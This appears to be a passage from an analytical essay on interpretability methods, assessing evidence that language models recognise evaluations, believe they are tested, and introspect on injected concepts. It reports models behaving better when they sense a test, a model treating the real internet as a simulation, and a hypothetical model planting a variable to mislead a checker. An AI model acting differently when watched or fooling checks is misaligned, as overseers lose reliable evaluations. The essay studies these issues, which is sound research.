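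Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that nobody can intervene on a whole without also intervening on its parts. Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replied in 2021 that experiments described as intervening on a whole should be understood as changing a mechanism's input and observing the parts between input and output. Editing a network's input and recording its activations fits this description, so the objection does little to weaken such experiments.

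A more serious problem is that a part can pass both of Craver's experiments and still contribute nothing to ordinary behaviour. Activation h2 in toy network C is an example because it affects the output only through the hidden pathway. Craver's experiments need a third, which tests whether the part affects behaviour at the values it takes in ordinary runs.

Anthropic took 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 and looked at those that didn't mention evaluation. Among these, the activity of four awareness-related features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. Anthropic stresses that the features explain only a small part of the variation. The result is still useful because no steering was involved, but it is a correlation, and another property of the prompts could explain it.

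A better experiment would apply the same vector to prompts that the model already takes to be real. Steering should have little effect on these prompts if it works by suppressing awareness of evaluation, but it should worsen behaviour if it damages caution or reasoning. The financial-crimes test comes closest to this experiment, since the model mentioned evaluation in only 10% of its responses. Steering produced no misaligned actions in that test, which fits the awareness explanation, but the model may also have had other strong reasons to refuse.

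*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that suppressing test awareness made some models safer and others, such as Qwen3, more harmful. We would not expect the safer behaviour if steering only damaged safeguards, or if test awareness always made models behave well.

Researchers can also train a model whose behaviour in deployment they know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to write type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluation but not in deployment. Steering made the model act as it does in deployment. This shows that the technique can work when the difference in behaviour is known and harmless, but not that the vectors for Sonnet 4.5 were equally selective.

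The evidence supports the claim that some directions related to tests and fiction affect Sonnet 4.5's behaviour more than random directions do. It gives weaker support to the claim that the model behaved well because it was aware of being tested. Anthropic concludes that the model's avoidance of misaligned behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, but adds that this needn't involve strategic deception, since noticing a test could remind the model of its principles. The 8% and 9% figures are not estimates of how often the model misbehaves in real use, because steering produces states that prompts almost certainly don't.

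### When a state works as a belief

Evidence that meets Harding's third criterion comes closer to showing belief. If a state represents that the situation is a test, the state should be able to occur when the situation is real, and the model should then act as if it were being tested.

Researchers can cause a model to misrepresent something by intervening on its internal states, as when they edited Othello-GPT's representation of the board or another model's representation of who saw what in a story. Misrepresentation also seems to arise without any intervention. After investigating several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that Claude tended to "disregard or misinterpret evidence" that it was on the real internet. A model that mistakes the real internet for a simulation, and acts accordingly, may be misrepresenting its situation. To show that a particular internal state was responsible,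 researchers would need to find that state in those runs and correct it.

Input edits can test whether a model acts on a mistaken conclusion about its setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how often a model takes harmful actions after concluding that its situation isn't real. Mythos 5.1 did so significantly less often than Mythos 5. Models that conclude "this is a simulation" can therefore act differently, depending on what else influences their choices. Beliefs usually work this way, leading to different actions when combined with different goals.

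The main objection to the third criterion is that we can't call a state mistaken until we know what it represents. Donnelly and colleagues' model added its sign to 14.8% of responses to real conversations. Many of these are errors if the sign means "this is an evaluation", but they may all be correct if it means "this looks like an exam question". The sign's rank correlation was 0.42 with the original model's mentions of test-like questions and −0.09 with its mentions of the evaluator's intent. So in this model, "this looks like an exam question" may be the better interpretation.

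More varied prompts can help show whether an internal state represents evaluation or exam format. A student might ask the model a real exam question, and a safety tester might write a casual message with no exam format. The state should be active only for the tester's message if it represents evaluation, and only for the student's question if it represents exam format.

A state can meet all three criteria without being a belief. A thermostat next to a lamp registers a warm room when the room is cold, and turns off the heating. Its sensor carries information about the temperature, which the thermostat uses, and can misrepresent it, but few people would say that the thermostat believes anything. The word "belief" suggests a state that responds to many kinds of evidence, combines with different goals and affects behaviour in many tasks. Some philosophers also require consciousness or a certain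 history of learning, and neither input edits nor patches can settle whether they are right.

On the less demanding view, experiments could support the claim that a model believes it is being tested. Different signs of a test, such as an implausible company name, an exam format or a direct statement, should produce the same internal state. Good evidence in the prompt that the situation is real should weaken that state. Patching the state into another run should change several behaviours in sensible ways. For example, it might make the model more careful in a test of honesty, and more willing to attempt a dangerous-looking task in an exercise it has good reason to think is harmless. No study of evaluation awareness described here has done all of this.

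A model's beliefs can also depend on things other than evidence. Anthropic measures *motivated reasoning*, in which a model reaches a conclusion that is convenient for its task and would reach a different one if the task changed. Its example is a model that reasons its way to the view that its environment is simulated. An input edit can test for this by changing which conclusion would help with the task while keeping the evidence about the environment fixed.

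A claim about intention needs evidence that the model selects its actions for their expected result. In the macro example, researchers could tell the model that nobody will check the file for macros. If the misleading variable disappears, its presence depends on the model expecting a check. They could then replace the simple check with one that the variable can't fool. A model that intends to mislead the checker should look for another way to do so, whereas a habit of adding reassuring variables gives no reason to expect this. They could also patch the suspected internal state to find out whether it mediates the effect.

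### Reports about an injected concept

A model's reports about its internal states are hard to interpret as evidence because the model can work out a plausible report from the text in its prompt. If a prompt mentions the sea and the model reports thinking about the sea, the report may depend only on that text. Changing the prompt changes both the text and the internal state, which makes it hard to tell which one the report depends on.

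An internal intervention can separate introspection from inference based on the prompt. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic computed a vector for a concept by taking a model's activations on a word and subtracting its average activations on other words. Lindsey then added the vector to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. Lindsey knew which concept had been injected, but the model couldn't learn this from the prompt.

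Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the study, detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. In some responses, it reported noticing something before it had written any word related to the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text.

Naming the injected concept is weak evidence by itself, since steering towards a concept makes a model more likely to mention it. That doesn't explain why the model reports that something unusual is present. It might do so because steering makes it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked for this by injecting concepts while asking questions whose correct answer was no.

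A deeper objection is that the model may detect an abnormality without recognising its content. Injection creates an off-distribution state, and later layers might respond to how unusual it is. The model would then report an injected thought, and the vector would separately make the matching word more likely. Together, these effects would look like introspection even though the model had no access to the thought's content.

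Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found evidence for part of this account in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (2026). They repeated the experiment with large open-weight models and concluded that the models have some direct access to the fact that their state is abnormal, but often can't identify the concept. When the models guessed wrongly, they tended to name common, concrete things such as apples. They also partly inferred that something was wrong from how unlikely the text seemed.

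A model that detects an abnormality is still responding to an internal state, so these results don't mean its reports are just guesses. But a model that could only detect abnormalities couldn't reliably report what it had been thinking about, such as whether it was a test or a trick.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is harder to explain by abnormality alone, because an unusual intervention made the model less likely to report that something had gone wrong. Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the matching concept into the activations before the word, the model more often accepted the word as intended. The result suggests that the model compares the word with earlier activations, and that the content of those activations affects its answer. It also shows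 that an experimenter can make the model claim an intention it never had.

Models can learn to describe the content of their activations better. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe which inputs activate a given direction in Llama-3.1-8B. They inserted the direction at the first layer of the describing model, in the position of a word, and compared the model's description with an existing one.

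| Model that gives the description | Agreement with the existing description (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained, best version | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 |

Li and colleagues interpret such results as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own internals. But a closely related model did just as well, so the advantage seems to come from having similar activations, not from being the same model. Consistent with this, the larger Llama improved from 63.9 to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a map between the two models' activations. The experiment also gives the model a direction to interpret, much as a prompt gives it a word, so it doesn't test whether the model detects that direction when it arises during ordinary processing.

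Even if a model can accurately report concepts injected into its activations, its reports about its ordinary states may be inaccurate. For evaluation awareness, a closer experiment would copy activations from a run on an obvious evaluation into a run on an ordinary request, then ask the model whether it had taken the request for an evaluation. A useful control would copy activations from another ordinary request, which would mix two runs in a similar way without adding information about evaluation. If the model answered "yes" equally often in both cases, its answers would be evidence that its activations had been disturbed rather than evidence of evaluation awareness.
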